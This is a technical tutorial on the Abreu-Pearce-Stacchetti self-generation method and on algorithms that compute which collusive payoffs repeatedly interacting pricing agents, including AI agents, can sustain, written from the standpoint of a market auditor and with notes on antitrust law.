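# Computing which collusive outcomes repeatedly interacting AI agents can sustain: the Abreu-Pearce-Stacchetti method

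## Repeated games, tacit collusion and the auditor's question

A repeated game is a model of agents who face the same decision many times and can react to what the others did before. Economists use it to study how sellers keep prices up without a contract. Each seller refrains from undercutting because of the threat that the others would respond with low prices. The model also applies when software sets the prices. In papers from 1986 and 1990, the economists Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed how to characterise every outcome that such threats can support among rational agents, and later algorithms compute those outcomes for a given market. An outside auditor of a market of AI agents, such as a competition authority or the platform on which the agents trade, could use these algorithms to learn how high threats alone can hold prices.

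### One period

The stage game is the one-period game that the agents repeat. It consists of the agents, the actions available to each, and the payoff g_i(a) that agent i receives when the agents choose the combination of actions a. For example, two sellers can each charge a High or a Low price. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff, and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2: High | Agent 2: Low |
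|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: High** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Agent 1: Low** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. Both sellers charging High is not an equilibrium, because either could earn 6 instead of 4 by switching to Low. If the rival charges Low, a seller earns 2 by charging Low and 0 by charging High. Low therefore earns 2 more than High whatever the rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge Low, and each then earns half of what it would if both charged High.

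An agent's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it best responds to their actions. In the two-price game, a rival does the most harm by charging Low, and the agent's best reply then earns 2. No equilibrium of the one-period or repeated game can give an agent less than its minmax payoff, because the agent can secure that much on its own. In this game the minmax payoff equals the Nash payoff. In many games the minmax payoff is lower, which leaves room for punishments harsher than a return to the one-period equilibrium.

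### Many periods

When the game repeats, a strategy is a full plan: it assigns an action to every possible history of past play. The basic theory assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that every agent observes all past actions exactly. An agent weighs next period's payoff by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, relative to this period's, and its discounted average payoff is

(1 − δ) × [g_i(a⁰) + δ g_i(a¹) + δ² g_i(a²) + …],

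where aᵗ is the combination of actions in period t. The factor (1 − δ) puts the sum back on the scale of a single period, so that a steady 4 is worth 4. A list of these averages, one for each agent, is a payoff profile. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, gives two readings of δ: it can measure patience, or it can be the probability that the game continues after each period. On the second reading a δ of 0.9 means ten periods on average.

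Suppose both sellers plan to charge High until one of them charges Low, and to charge Low forever after that. A seller who follows the plan earns 4 each period. One who undercuts earns 6 once and 2 in every later period, for an average of 6(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 6 − 4δ. Following the plan is therefore at least as good as undercutting when δ is 1/2 or more. Undercutting averages only 2.8 at δ = 0.8, but it averages 4.8 at δ = 0.3, so the plan can't be sustained there.

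The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the general threshold for plans of this kind as δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − n), where v is the payoff from compliance, d is the payoff in the period of the best deviation and n is the Nash payoff that follows. For the two-price game, the threshold is (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 1/2.

### Threats that agents would carry out

A threat can deter only if the agent who makes it would carry it out. Ali gives an example in which Ann and Bob can earn 5 each, Ann can grab 6 and leave Bob 2, and Bob has an action that gives Ann 0 and himself −10. If Ann believes that Bob would respond to a grab by taking that action forever, she doesn't grab, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. But it would be irrational for Bob to carry out the threat. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring that no agent can gain by deviating after any history,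 including histories that never occur in equilibrium.

The one-shot deviation principle makes equilibrium manageable to check, even though an agent could deviate in infinitely many ways after infinitely many histories. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no agent can gain by departing from its strategy once, after a single history, and following it again from then on. The proof in Ali's notes starts from a complicated deviation that gains some amount ε. Because of discounting, payoffs after some distant date are worth less than ε/2 in all, so the deviation is still profitable if the agent abandons it at that date, which leaves only finitely many departures. If the last departure is profitable by itself, it is the one-shot deviation that the principle requires. If not, the proof removes it and checks the one before. One of them must be profitable, because otherwise the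 whole deviation could not have gained anything.

For the plan with permanent Low prices, we need to check only two kinds of history. If nobody has undercut yet, the sum above shows that a seller gains nothing by undercutting when δ ≥ 1/2. If somebody has, both sellers charge Low, and a seller who switched to High for one period would lose 2 and change nothing afterwards. So the plan is subgame-perfect for all these values of δ.

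When both sellers play tit-for-tat, each starts High and then copies the rival's last price. This is a Nash equilibrium at δ = 0.8, but the threat to punish undercutting is not credible. After the rival undercuts, the seller replies with a Low price while the rival copies the seller's earlier High price, and each seller's payoff then alternates between 6 and 0. The retaliating seller earns a discounted average of 6/(1 + δ), about 3.3. By charging High once instead, it would restore mutual High prices and earn 4 per period, so it prefers not to retaliate.

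Standard models also allow public randomization, a random draw that all agents see before they act and can condition their actions on. If the agents toss a coin each period to decide whether both charge High or agent 1 alone undercuts, the expected payoffs are (5, 2). Public randomization makes the set of equilibrium payoffs convex, because the agents can achieve any weighted average of two equilibrium profiles by using the draw to choose between them at the start. Sellers in a market rarely randomize jointly, but patient sellers can come close to the same averages by alternating between outcomes.

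### The folk theorem

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the classic result on which payoffs threats can support when agents are patient. A payoff profile is feasible if it is a weighted average of stage-game payoffs. With two agents, any feasible profile that gives each agent more than its minmax payoff can be achieved in some subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is close enough to 1. In the two-price game, this covers everything inside the four-sided region with corners (2, 2), (5, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 5).

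Their proof for two agents constructs the equilibrium strategies. After any deviation, both agents hold each other to the minmax for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original path. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. With three or more agents, the result needs an extra condition, that the set of payoffs has as many dimensions as there are agents, so that those who carry out a punishment can be rewarded later. Fudenberg and Maskin give a counterexample without this condition, in which three agents always receive identical payoffs. Each agent's minmax payoff is 0, yet for any δ below 1, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4.

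The theorem is nearly useless to an auditor, who needs to know which profiles the agents can sustain in one market with one δ, perhaps 0.6. It guarantees only that the agents can sustain each profile once δ exceeds some threshold below 1, and that threshold differs from profile to profile.

The difference can be drastic. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which the agents must defect in every period when δ is below 1/2, while at exactly 1/2 many more equilibria appear. The two-price game has the same jump. Charging High lowers a seller's profit by 2 today whatever the rival does. If charging Low leads to a future worth 2 per period on average, the seller will charge High only if that leads to a future worth at least 2/δ, which is more than 4 when δ is below 1/2. The market never yields more than 8 in total, so the two sellers cannot both expect more than 4, and at most one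 of them charges High in any period. The total then never exceeds 6, so a seller who expects more than 4 leaves the rival with less than 2, and the rival can always do better by charging Low. At δ = 0.49, therefore, the sellers cannot sustain High prices alone, together or in turns.

Testing only the simple plan, which punishes deviation with a permanent return to the one-period equilibrium, is not enough either. If the plan works, the outcome is sustainable, but if it fails, the outcome may still be sustainable in games with harsher credible punishments. Fudenberg and Maskin recount that Abreu had shown that any outcome an equilibrium can sustain can also be sustained by threatening a deviating agent with its worst equilibrium. But that worst equilibrium belongs to the set the auditor is trying to find, which makes the problem circular. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti resolved this with an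 operator, B, that acts on whole sets of payoffs. It finds the equilibrium payoff set V*, which contains all payoff profiles of pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibria with public randomization, for a given stage game and δ. An outcome is sustainable if its profile belongs to V*.

### Tacit collusion

Tacit collusion is mutual restraint, reached without an agreement, that harms a third party, usually the buyer. Each agent passes up a gain it could take because of how the others would respond. The payoff table leaves out buyers, so it doesn't show this harm. Two fishing fleets that limit their catch to preserve a shared stock may satisfy exactly the same inequalities as two sellers who avoid a price war, yet most people would approve of what the fleets are doing.

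*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. High prices alone do not establish collusion, because a government price floor also produces them without any such strategies. An auditor who finds sellers at High must therefore settle three separate questions.

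- **Can threats sustain the outcome?** This depends on the stage game and δ, and the computation of V* answers it for rational agents.
- **Do threats in fact sustain it?** This depends on what the agents at work in the market would do after a price cut, including one that nobody has yet tried.
- **Is it unlawful?** This depends on the legal regime and, in the United States, largely on how the sellers came to restrain themselves.

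Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a result by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and three colleagues in which high prices arise without any threat. One seller uses a learning algorithm which guarantees that, in hindsight, it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. Its rival draws prices at random from fixed probabilities that favour very high prices, regardless of what the first seller does. Prices end up high, and neither seller would profit from switching to a different algorithm. Whether to call this collusion is disputed. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, would not, because he holds that collusion requires two participants.

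The legal test is different again. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts have come to read this as requiring an agreement. In Judge Richard Posner's words, quoted by Harrington, the section "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) attributes part of the courts' reluctance to prohibit collusion without an agreement to the practical difficulty of ordering a firm to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

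Recent cases have mostly concerned sellers who share pricing software. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, in an opinion by Judge McKee (2026), revived a complaint that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room prices through a common software provider. The only earlier appellate ruling on such software, from the Ninth Circuit, had gone the other way, according to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), claims tend to survive early dismissal if rivals fed confidential data into a shared pool that the software used to make its recommendations, and to fail if they did not.

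That leaves agents that learn or reason separately, each from its own data, largely outside the prohibition. Sethi (2026) disputes this in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion among human managers do not apply to algorithms. In the European Union, the rules on dominant firms offer a second route to enforcement. The guidelines the Commission adopted in September 2026 have an expanded chapter on tacit collusion by jointly dominant firms, though White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* notes that such enforcement has been rare.

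### Q-learners and language-model agents

Economists who simulate algorithmic pricing have often worked with Q-learners. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a: its current estimate of the total discounted payoff from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. In the two-price game, if the situation is last period's pair of prices, the table has eight entries. After each period the learner observes its payoff π and the new situation s′, and revises the entry it has just used:

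Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.8, the entry for High stands at 15, the learner earns 4, and the best entry in the new situation is 20. The revised entry is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.8 × 20) = 15.5. Most of the time the learner picks the action with the highest entry, and now and then it tries one at random. It has no model of its rival, whose reactions reach it only through the payoffs and situations that follow each price.

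To run a language-model agent, a program prompts a large language model, a system trained to continue text, in each period with a description of the market, an instruction such as to maximise long-run profit, and a record of past prices and earnings. The model's reply contains the next price. Its parameters usually stay fixed during play, so it carries over from earlier periods only what the program includes in the prompt. The designer of a Q-learner must choose a δ for the update rule, but a language-model agent has no δ unless somebody writes one into the prompt, and even then the model need not act on it.

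## The self-generation theorem

A strategy in the two-price game has to name a price for every possible history, and after ten periods there are more than a million histories, so no auditor can check strategies one by one. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) avoids this search by reducing the repeated game to a family of one-period games. It studies a cartel whose members see only a noisy market price. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) extends the technique to a broad class of games. The theory is simpler when agents see each other's actions exactly. For that version, *An Algorithm for Two-Player Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu and Sannikov, 2012) cites *Strongly Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Infinitely Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*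 (Cronshaw and Luenberger, 1994) and teaching notes by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti.

### Promises in place of strategies

The repeated game that begins tomorrow is identical to the one that began today. So if agents play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, what they do from tomorrow on is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the same game, whatever happened today. That future affects an agent's choice today only through the payoff it will bring. We can therefore replace the infinite plan with today's actions a, the continuation payoff w if everyone complies, and a lower continuation payoff for any agent who doesn't.

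Suppose δ is 0.5 in the two-price game, and the sellers expect payoffs of (4, 4) from tomorrow on if both charge High today and (2, 2) otherwise. Adding half of today's payoff to half of the payoff expected from tomorrow on gives a new one-period game. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018) calls this the augmented game.

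| | Agent 2: High | Agent 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: High** | 4, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1: Low** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both sellers charging High is a Nash equilibrium of this table, but not a strict one, because a seller who undercuts also gets 4. The equilibrium depends on the promises, which are credible only if some equilibrium of the repeated game delivers (4, 4) and another delivers (2, 2). The theorem is about sets of promised payoffs in which each payoff can be supported by promises from the same set.

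### Two conditions and an operator

Let W be a closed and bounded set of payoff profiles from which the agents may draw their continuation payoffs. Write P_i(W) for the worst punishment, the lowest payoff that agent i receives anywhere in W. Write h_i(a) for the deviation gain, the most that agent i can add to this period's payoff by leaving its part of a while the others keep to theirs. The set W supports a profile v today if there are actions a and a continuation payoff w in W such that

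v = (1 − δ) g(a) + δw, and

δ(w_i − P_i(W)) ≥ (1 − δ) h_i(a) for every agent i.

The first condition requires today's payoffs and the promise to add up to v. In the second, the left side is what an agent would lose from tomorrow on by deviating, and the right side is what it would gain today.

The operator B maps the set W to B(W), the set of all profiles that W supports and all their weighted averages. Public randomization makes the averages possible.

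B is monotone, which means that a larger set of promises supports every payoff that a smaller set inside it supports. Suppose W′ contains W. Every continuation payoff in W is also available in W′, and the worst punishment in W′ is at least as harsh as the worst in W, so the left side of the second condition cannot fall. Any a and w that work with W therefore also work with W′, so B(W) lies inside B(W′).

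### Why a self-generating set contains only equilibrium payoffs

A set W is self-generating if it lies inside B(W), that is, if promises from W can support every profile in W. The main theorem is that every bounded self-generating set lies inside V*. The proof builds an equilibrium for an arbitrary profile v in W.

1. Since v lies in B(W), it is a weighted average of profiles that W supports. The agents use a public draw with those weights to pick one of them, and it comes with actions a and a continuation payoff w.
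2. The agents play a.
3. If everyone complied, the target for the next period is w. If agent i alone deviated, the new target is the profile in W that is worst for agent i. If two or more agents deviated at once, the agents carry on as if nobody had.
4. The new target is again in W, so the agents return to the first step.

These instructions cover every history, so they give each agent a complete strategy. We still need to check that the strategies yield v and that no agent gains by deviating.

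After T periods, the payoffs that the agents have received and the outstanding promise, weighted by δ^T, add up to v on average. All promises come from a bounded set, so the weighted promise vanishes as T grows, and the actual payoffs alone must add up to v on average. The theorem would fail without the bound, because agents could justify any payoff with a larger promise for tomorrow, justify that promise with a still larger one for the day after, and so on, without ever receiving what was promised.

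An agent that complies at some history gets (1 − δ)g_i(a) + δw_i. If it deviates once and then returns to the instructions, it gets at most (1 − δ)(g_i(a) + h_i(a)) + δP_i(W). The second condition is exactly that the first amount is at least as large as this bound. So no agent gains from a one-shot deviation after any history, and by the one-shot deviation principle the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Hence v belongs to V*.

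The theorem lets an auditor certify an outcome without computing all of V*. Ali's first example of a self-generating set has only two profiles, one for mutual effort and one for mutual shirking. Similarly, the two profiles (4, 4) and (2, 2) are enough to show that sellers in the two-price game can sustain High prices at δ = 0.5.

### V* is the largest such set

V* also generates itself. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium, let a be the actions prescribed after the first public draw. If everyone complies, the continuation is an equilibrium, so its payoff w is in V*. If agent i deviates, the continuation is also an equilibrium, so it gives agent i at least P_i(V*). Agent i doesn't gain by deviating, so it also wouldn't gain if its continuation payoff after deviating were lowered to P_i(V*). Both conditions therefore hold with W = V*, so V* lies inside B(V*).

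A set that lacks some of its boundary points may have no lowest payoff, so *Repeated Games* first adds any missing boundary points to V*. The argument above shows that the enlarged set generates itself. By the main theorem, the enlarged set then lies inside V*, so V* already contained all its boundary points.

V*, the largest bounded self-generating set, is also a fixed point of B. Since V* lies inside B(V*) and B is monotone, B(V*) lies inside B(B(V*)). B(V*) is therefore self-generating and so contained in V*, which means that B(V*) = V*. B can also have smaller fixed points. In the two-price game, the set containing only the profile (2, 2) is a fixed point at every δ, because when Low prices will follow forever regardless of what happens today, Low prices today are an equilibrium and again yield (2, 2). A procedure that starts from a small set can therefore stop before it reaches V*.

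### Shrinking the feasible set

To find the largest fixed point, V*, we start from the set W⁰ of all feasible payoffs, which contains V*, and apply B repeatedly: W¹ = B(W⁰), W² = B(W¹), and so on. W¹ lies inside W⁰ because an average of today's payoffs and a feasible promise is itself feasible. By monotonicity, W² then lies inside W¹, and each later set lies inside the one before. Every set also contains V*. Since V* lies inside W⁰, monotonicity implies that B(V*), which equals V*, lies inside W¹, and the same step applies to each later set.

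It remains to show that everything outside V* eventually drops out. Take a profile v that survives every round.

- For each n, Wⁿ contains promises that support v, either directly or as a weighted average of a few supported profiles.
- There are only finitely many combinations of actions, so v relies on the same ones in infinitely many rounds.
- Along those rounds, the promises and weights stay within a bounded region, so some subsequence of them settles down to a limit. The limiting promises belong to every Wⁿ, because the sets are closed and each contains the next.
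- The worst punishments P_i(Wⁿ) rise towards the worst punishment in the set of survivors. The second condition is a weak inequality, so it still holds in the limit.

Promises that survive therefore support v. The set of surviving payoffs is thus self-generating, so by the main theorem it lies inside V*. If the stage game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, V* may be empty. Abreu and Sannikov note that when it is, the sets become empty after finitely many rounds.

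A notebook by Coleman and Sargent illustrates this with a game in which two prisoners earn 9 each if both stay silent and 3 each if both betray, and δ is 0.75. The lowest payoff in the set is 2.71 after ten applications of B, 2.98 after twenty and 2.999 after thirty, converging to 3. The early sets contain punishments that no rational agent would carry out, and repeatedly applying B removes them. Each removal weakens the available threats, which may also remove some of the better outcomes that depended on them.

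### Only the worst punishment matters

An equilibrium could punish a small price cut mildly and a large one harshly. The second condition uses only the worst punishment, P_i(W), whatever the size of the cut. This loses no generality because, as Coleman and Sargent explain, if a mild punishment is enough to deter an agent, the worst one is too.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, turned this observation into a result about strategies. A simple strategy profile for n agents consists of n + 1 paths of play: an initial path and one punishment path for each agent. Whenever an agent deviates alone, from any path, its own punishment path begins. Abreu calls the n punishment paths a simple penal code. He proved that a subgame-perfect simple strategy profile can produce any path that an equilibrium can produce. With discounting, agents therefore don't need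 to "make the punishment fit the crime." The proof is short once we know that V* is closed, since each agent then has a worst equilibrium. Replacing every punishment in a given equilibrium with the deviator's worst equilibrium makes deviating no more attractive than it was.

A harsh punishment often requires the punished agent to take part, and the agent may be tempted to refuse. Abreu's solution is to restart the punishment each time the agent refuses. *Repeated Games* illustrates this with Abreu's example of two firms that each choose a low, medium or high output.

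| | Firm 2: L | Firm 2: M | Firm 2: H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: L** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm 1: M** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **Firm 1: H** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The one-period Nash equilibrium is for both firms to produce M, with a payoff of 7 each. The minmax payoff is 0, the most a firm can get (by producing L) when its rival produces H. Suppose δ is 0.6 and the firms want to hold output at L. A firm that deviates to M gains 5 today, which is 2 after applying the weight 1 − δ = 0.4. If both firms then return to M permanently, the deviator loses 3 in each later period, which is 1.8 after applying the weight δ = 0.6. The loss is smaller than the gain, so the threat of returning to the Nash equilibrium does not deter the deviation.

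Now suppose the firms respond to a deviation by both producing H for one period and then returning to L. The punished firm gets 0.4 × (−15) + 0.6 × 10 = 0. Producing L during the punishment period would save it 15, which is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 today, but the punishment would then start again and it would lose 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain and loss are equal, so the firm is just willing to produce H. With a worst punishment payoff of 0, a firm that deviates from L gains 2 but loses 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the firms can easily sustain L.

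The firms can also hold a deviator to 0 by having it produce L forever while its rival produces H, which gives the rival 7. L is the deviator's best reply to H, so it has no reason to switch. The rival could earn 15 once by switching to M, but it would then become the punished firm and get 0 from the next period on. It therefore keeps punishing as long as 7 ≥ 15(1 − δ), which requires δ to be at least 8/15. The symmetric punishment with both firms at H requires at least 3/5, and the return to Nash requires at least 5/8. If δ is at least 8/15 but below 5/8, an auditor who tested only the return to Nash would wrongly conclude that the firms can't sustain the low output.

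Harsher punishments add low payoffs to V* as well as high ones. At δ = 0.6, the plan in which both firms start with H and then move to L is an equilibrium, and it gives each firm 0, far less than the 7 they would earn without threats. The worst punishments are also hard to find in practice. *Repeated Games* cites Abreu's 1986 work on quantity-setting firms to show how difficult the search can be even in a simple market. Computing V* with B makes a separate search unnecessary, because the same computation also finds the worst punishments.

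Learning algorithms may arrive at something like a simple penal code without computing one. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, model the retaliation that earlier experiments found among trained Q-learners as an implicit simple penal code. They assume this and don't claim to have proved it.

### The two-price game by hand

In the two-price game, the Nash payoff and the minmax payoff are both 2, so no punishment is harsher than permanent Low prices. Whatever the rival charges, the deviation gain is 2 for a seller who charges High and 0 for a seller who charges Low.

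Let δ be 0.5, and let W be the four-sided set with corners (2, 2), (2, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 2). The worst punishment in W is 2 for each agent. Because δ and 1 − δ are equal, the second condition reduces to w_i − 2 ≥ h_i(a). A seller will charge High only if its continuation payoff is at least 4. Each corner can be supported by continuation payoffs in W that satisfy the condition.

| Corner | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs today | Continuation payoff |
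|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Low | Low | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (4, 4) | High | High | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (5, 2) | Low | High | (6, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (2, 5) | High | Low | (0, 6) | (4, 4) |

The corner (5, 2) corresponds to an equilibrium in which agent 1 undercuts once while agent 2 charges High, and both charge High forever after. Agent 2 earns nothing today and 4 per period later, an average of 2. If it charged Low today instead, it would earn 2 in every period, so it has no reason to deviate.

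Since W supports its own corners, it also supports all weighted averages of them. W is therefore self-generating and lies inside V*. V* can't be larger than W, because W contains every feasible profile that gives both agents at least their minmax payoff. At δ = 0.5, the sellers can therefore sustain every payoff profile that is sustainable for very patient sellers under the folk theorem.

If we lower δ to 0.45, a seller who charges High needs a continuation payoff of at least 2/δ, or about 4.44. We can apply B to the same starting set W, since W contains V* at every δ.

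In the first round, no profile in W gives both agents 4.44, so they can no longer both charge High, but one of them still can. If agent 2 is to get 4.44 from tomorrow on, agent 1 can get at most 3.11 in W. With agent 1 at Low and agent 2 at High today, this yields (4.7, 2). B(W) is a triangle with corners (2, 2), (4.7, 2) and (2, 4.7), so the first round removes the profile (4, 4).

In the second round, the payoffs in the triangle add up to at most 6.7. A continuation payoff of 4.44 for agent 2 then leaves at most 2.26 for agent 1, and the best corner for agent 1 falls to about (4.32, 2). After that, neither agent can expect 4.44 in any continuation, so neither ever charges High. With both charging Low, each further round multiplies the distance from every remaining profile to (2, 2) by 0.45. The highest payoff for either agent falls to 3.04, then 2.47, then 2.21, and the limit is the single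 point (2, 2).

The same thing happens at every δ below 0.5, though the number of rounds varies. The earlier argument from the market's total profit ruled out High prices at all these discount factors, so V* contains only (2, 2).

### How V* changes with patience

V* never shrinks when δ rises. Pearce and colleagues derived this from self-generation, and the argument is simple with perfect monitoring and public randomization. Suppose that actions a and a continuation payoff w support a profile v in V* at some δ. At a higher discount factor δ′, today's payoffs carry less weight, so the same actions yield v with a continuation payoff closer to v. This new continuation payoff lies on the line between w and v, so it is also in V*, which is convex. The gain from deviating today shrinks by a factor of (1 − δ′)/(1 − δ), and the loss that deters it shrinks by no more than that. At δ = 0.8, for example,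 the corner (5, 2) still begins with Low for agent 1 and High for agent 2, but the continuation payoff is (4.75, 2.5) instead of (4, 4). Agent 2 would gain 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 by refusing to play High and would lose 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Without the public draw, punishments last a whole number of periods, so a punishment of the right length may not exist. In an example in *Repeated Games*, a two-period punishment holds an agent exactly to its minmax payoff when δ is about 0.71. At a slightly higher δ, the same punishment is too mild, but the agent would not submit to a third period.

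V* never shrinks as δ rises, but it can jump in size. In the two-price game it is a single point at δ = 0.49 and the full four-sided region at δ = 0.5. This happens because three of the four corners in the table, including (4, 4) itself, can be sustained only by promising (4, 4) in the future. When δ is too low for threats to enforce (4, 4), the other two can't be sustained either. An auditor whose estimate of δ is off by 0.01 could therefore conclude that the sellers can sustain every outcome above the minmax when they can sustain none, or the reverse.

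The same jump occurs when sellers can charge any price. *Repeated Games* considers n sellers of an identical product who have the same constant unit cost and split the market when they tie for the lowest price. A seller who undercuts slightly takes the whole profit for one period instead of 1/n of it, then earns nothing because competition drives the price down to cost. Sharing is therefore worthwhile when 1/n ≥ 1 − δ. This condition doesn't depend on the price, so every price above cost, up to the monopoly price, becomes sustainable at the same discount factor, 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Below that discount factor, the sellers can't sustain any profit.

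In other games V* has an intermediate size. Abreu and Sannikov compute it for two firms with three output levels and unequal payoffs, where the one-period Nash equilibrium pays (10, 4) and δ is only 0.3. V* is a hexagon. At the corner that is best for firm 2, play begins with firm 1 at low output and firm 2 at medium output, which pays (3, 13) in the first period. Firm 1 could gain 7 in that period by raising its output, so its continuation payoff must exceed its worst punishment by at least 7 × 0.7/0.3, or about 16.3. Since firm 1 can always secure a payoff of 1, it averages at least 7.3 at this corner, despite earning only 3 in the first period. On the upper edge of the hexagon, where neither firm can earn more without the other earning less, the firms must move between three combinations of outputs over time.

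## Bounding the set from outside and inside

Applying B by hand was easy in the two-price game because no set had more than four corners. In larger games, the number of corners can grow with every round. For each combination of actions, B keeps the part of W that satisfies the incentive condition (that no agent gains by deviating), scales it by δ and shifts it. Each piece can have as many corners as W or more, and B then joins the pieces from all combinations. According to Abreu and Sannikov, the set can have up to Mⁿ⁺¹ corners after n rounds, where M is the number of action combinations. For two firms with 15 output levels each, M is 225, so the limit is over 11 million corners after two rounds.

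Many games may stay far below the ceiling, but the computation can be slow even for a small game. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, ran B exactly on a prisoner's dilemma in which the agents see only a noisy signal of each other's actions. Reaching the 17th round took about 64 hours. Smoothing the boundary after each round cut the time to about ten minutes, but it deletes corners, so the simplified sets may leave out some equilibrium payoffs.

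Even unlimited computing time would not always give an exact answer. In the game with three output levels and unequal payoffs from the previous section, Abreu and Sannikov (2014) find that at δ = 0.4 one corner of V* gives firm 1 a payoff of (3,573 − √12,520,729)/80, or about 0.43. This number is irrational, and rounds of B that start from whole-number payoffs yield only rational numbers, so no finite number of rounds reaches it. *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) gives an example with more than two agents in which V* has infinitely many corners. A program therefore has to approximate V*, and the result is useful to an auditor only if it is clear whether the approximation contains V* or lies inside it.

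### A fixed number of edges

Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003), in *Computing Supergame Equilibria*, compute two convex sets, one that contains V* and one that lies inside it. The first is the outer approximation. For two agents, the algorithm starts with L directions spaced evenly around a circle, u_l = (cos(2πl/L), sin(2πl/L)) for l = 1, …, L. It stores a convex set W as L numbers c_1, …, c_L, which stand for the inequalities

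u_l · x ≤ c_l for l = 1, …, L.

Each inequality defines a straight edge that faces the direction u_l and lies at distance c_l from the origin. The program records only how far B(W) extends in each of the L directions, so the description stays the same size however complicated B(W) is.

Each step is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle these quickly. One round works as follows.

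1. For each agent i, find the worst punishment P_i(W) by minimising w_i subject to the L inequalities.
2. For each direction u_l and each combination of actions a, choose the continuation payoff w that solves

   maximise u_l · [(1 − δ) g(a) + δw]

   subject to u_k · w ≤ c_k for k = 1, …, L, and

   δ(w_i − P_i(W)) ≥ (1 − δ) h_i(a) for every agent i.

3. For each direction, take the largest of these maxima over all a as the new c_l. If no w satisfies the constraints for some a, then no promise in W can support a, and the program skips it.
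4. Replace the old numbers with the new ones and repeat until none of them changes by more than a small threshold.

With 72 directions and 225 combinations of actions, step 2 involves 16,200 linear programs per round. The directions can change between rounds. Yeltekin, Cai and Judd (2017), in *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, also tried adding directions where the boundary was still moving and dropping them where it was not.

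In the two-price game at δ = 0.5, V* is the four-sided region with corners (2, 2), (5, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 5). Suppose we use eight directions and start from the smallest eight-edged set around this region. In that set, each payoff is between 2 and 5, the two payoffs add up to between 4 and 8, and they differ by at most 3. The worst punishment is 2 for each agent, so a seller who charges High needs a promise of at least 4. For the direction (1, 0), which measures agent 1's payoff, the four linear programs give the following results.

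| Agent 1, agent 2 | Smallest promises allowed | Highest promise to agent 1 | Agent 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | 4, 4 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |
| High, Low | 4, 2 | 5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Low, High | 2, 4 | 4 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 |
| Low, Low | 2, 2 | 5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 |

The largest value is 5, so this edge stays where it was. The other seven don't move, and the algorithm stops after one round. Its final set has an area of 7, while V* has an area of 6. The excess includes the corner (5, 3), which isn't feasible because no mixture of the four outcomes yields it. The algorithm doesn't remove this corner because none of the eight edges is parallel to the side of V* that runs from (4, 4) to (5, 2).

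### What the outer set rules out

The outer set contains V* no matter how early the computation stops, because B never removes a payoff in V* and the new edges enclose all of B(W). A payoff profile outside the outer set is therefore not sustainable. Rounding errors could in principle push an edge too far inwards. Yeltekin and colleagues guard against this at the start by adding a small margin to their initial set.

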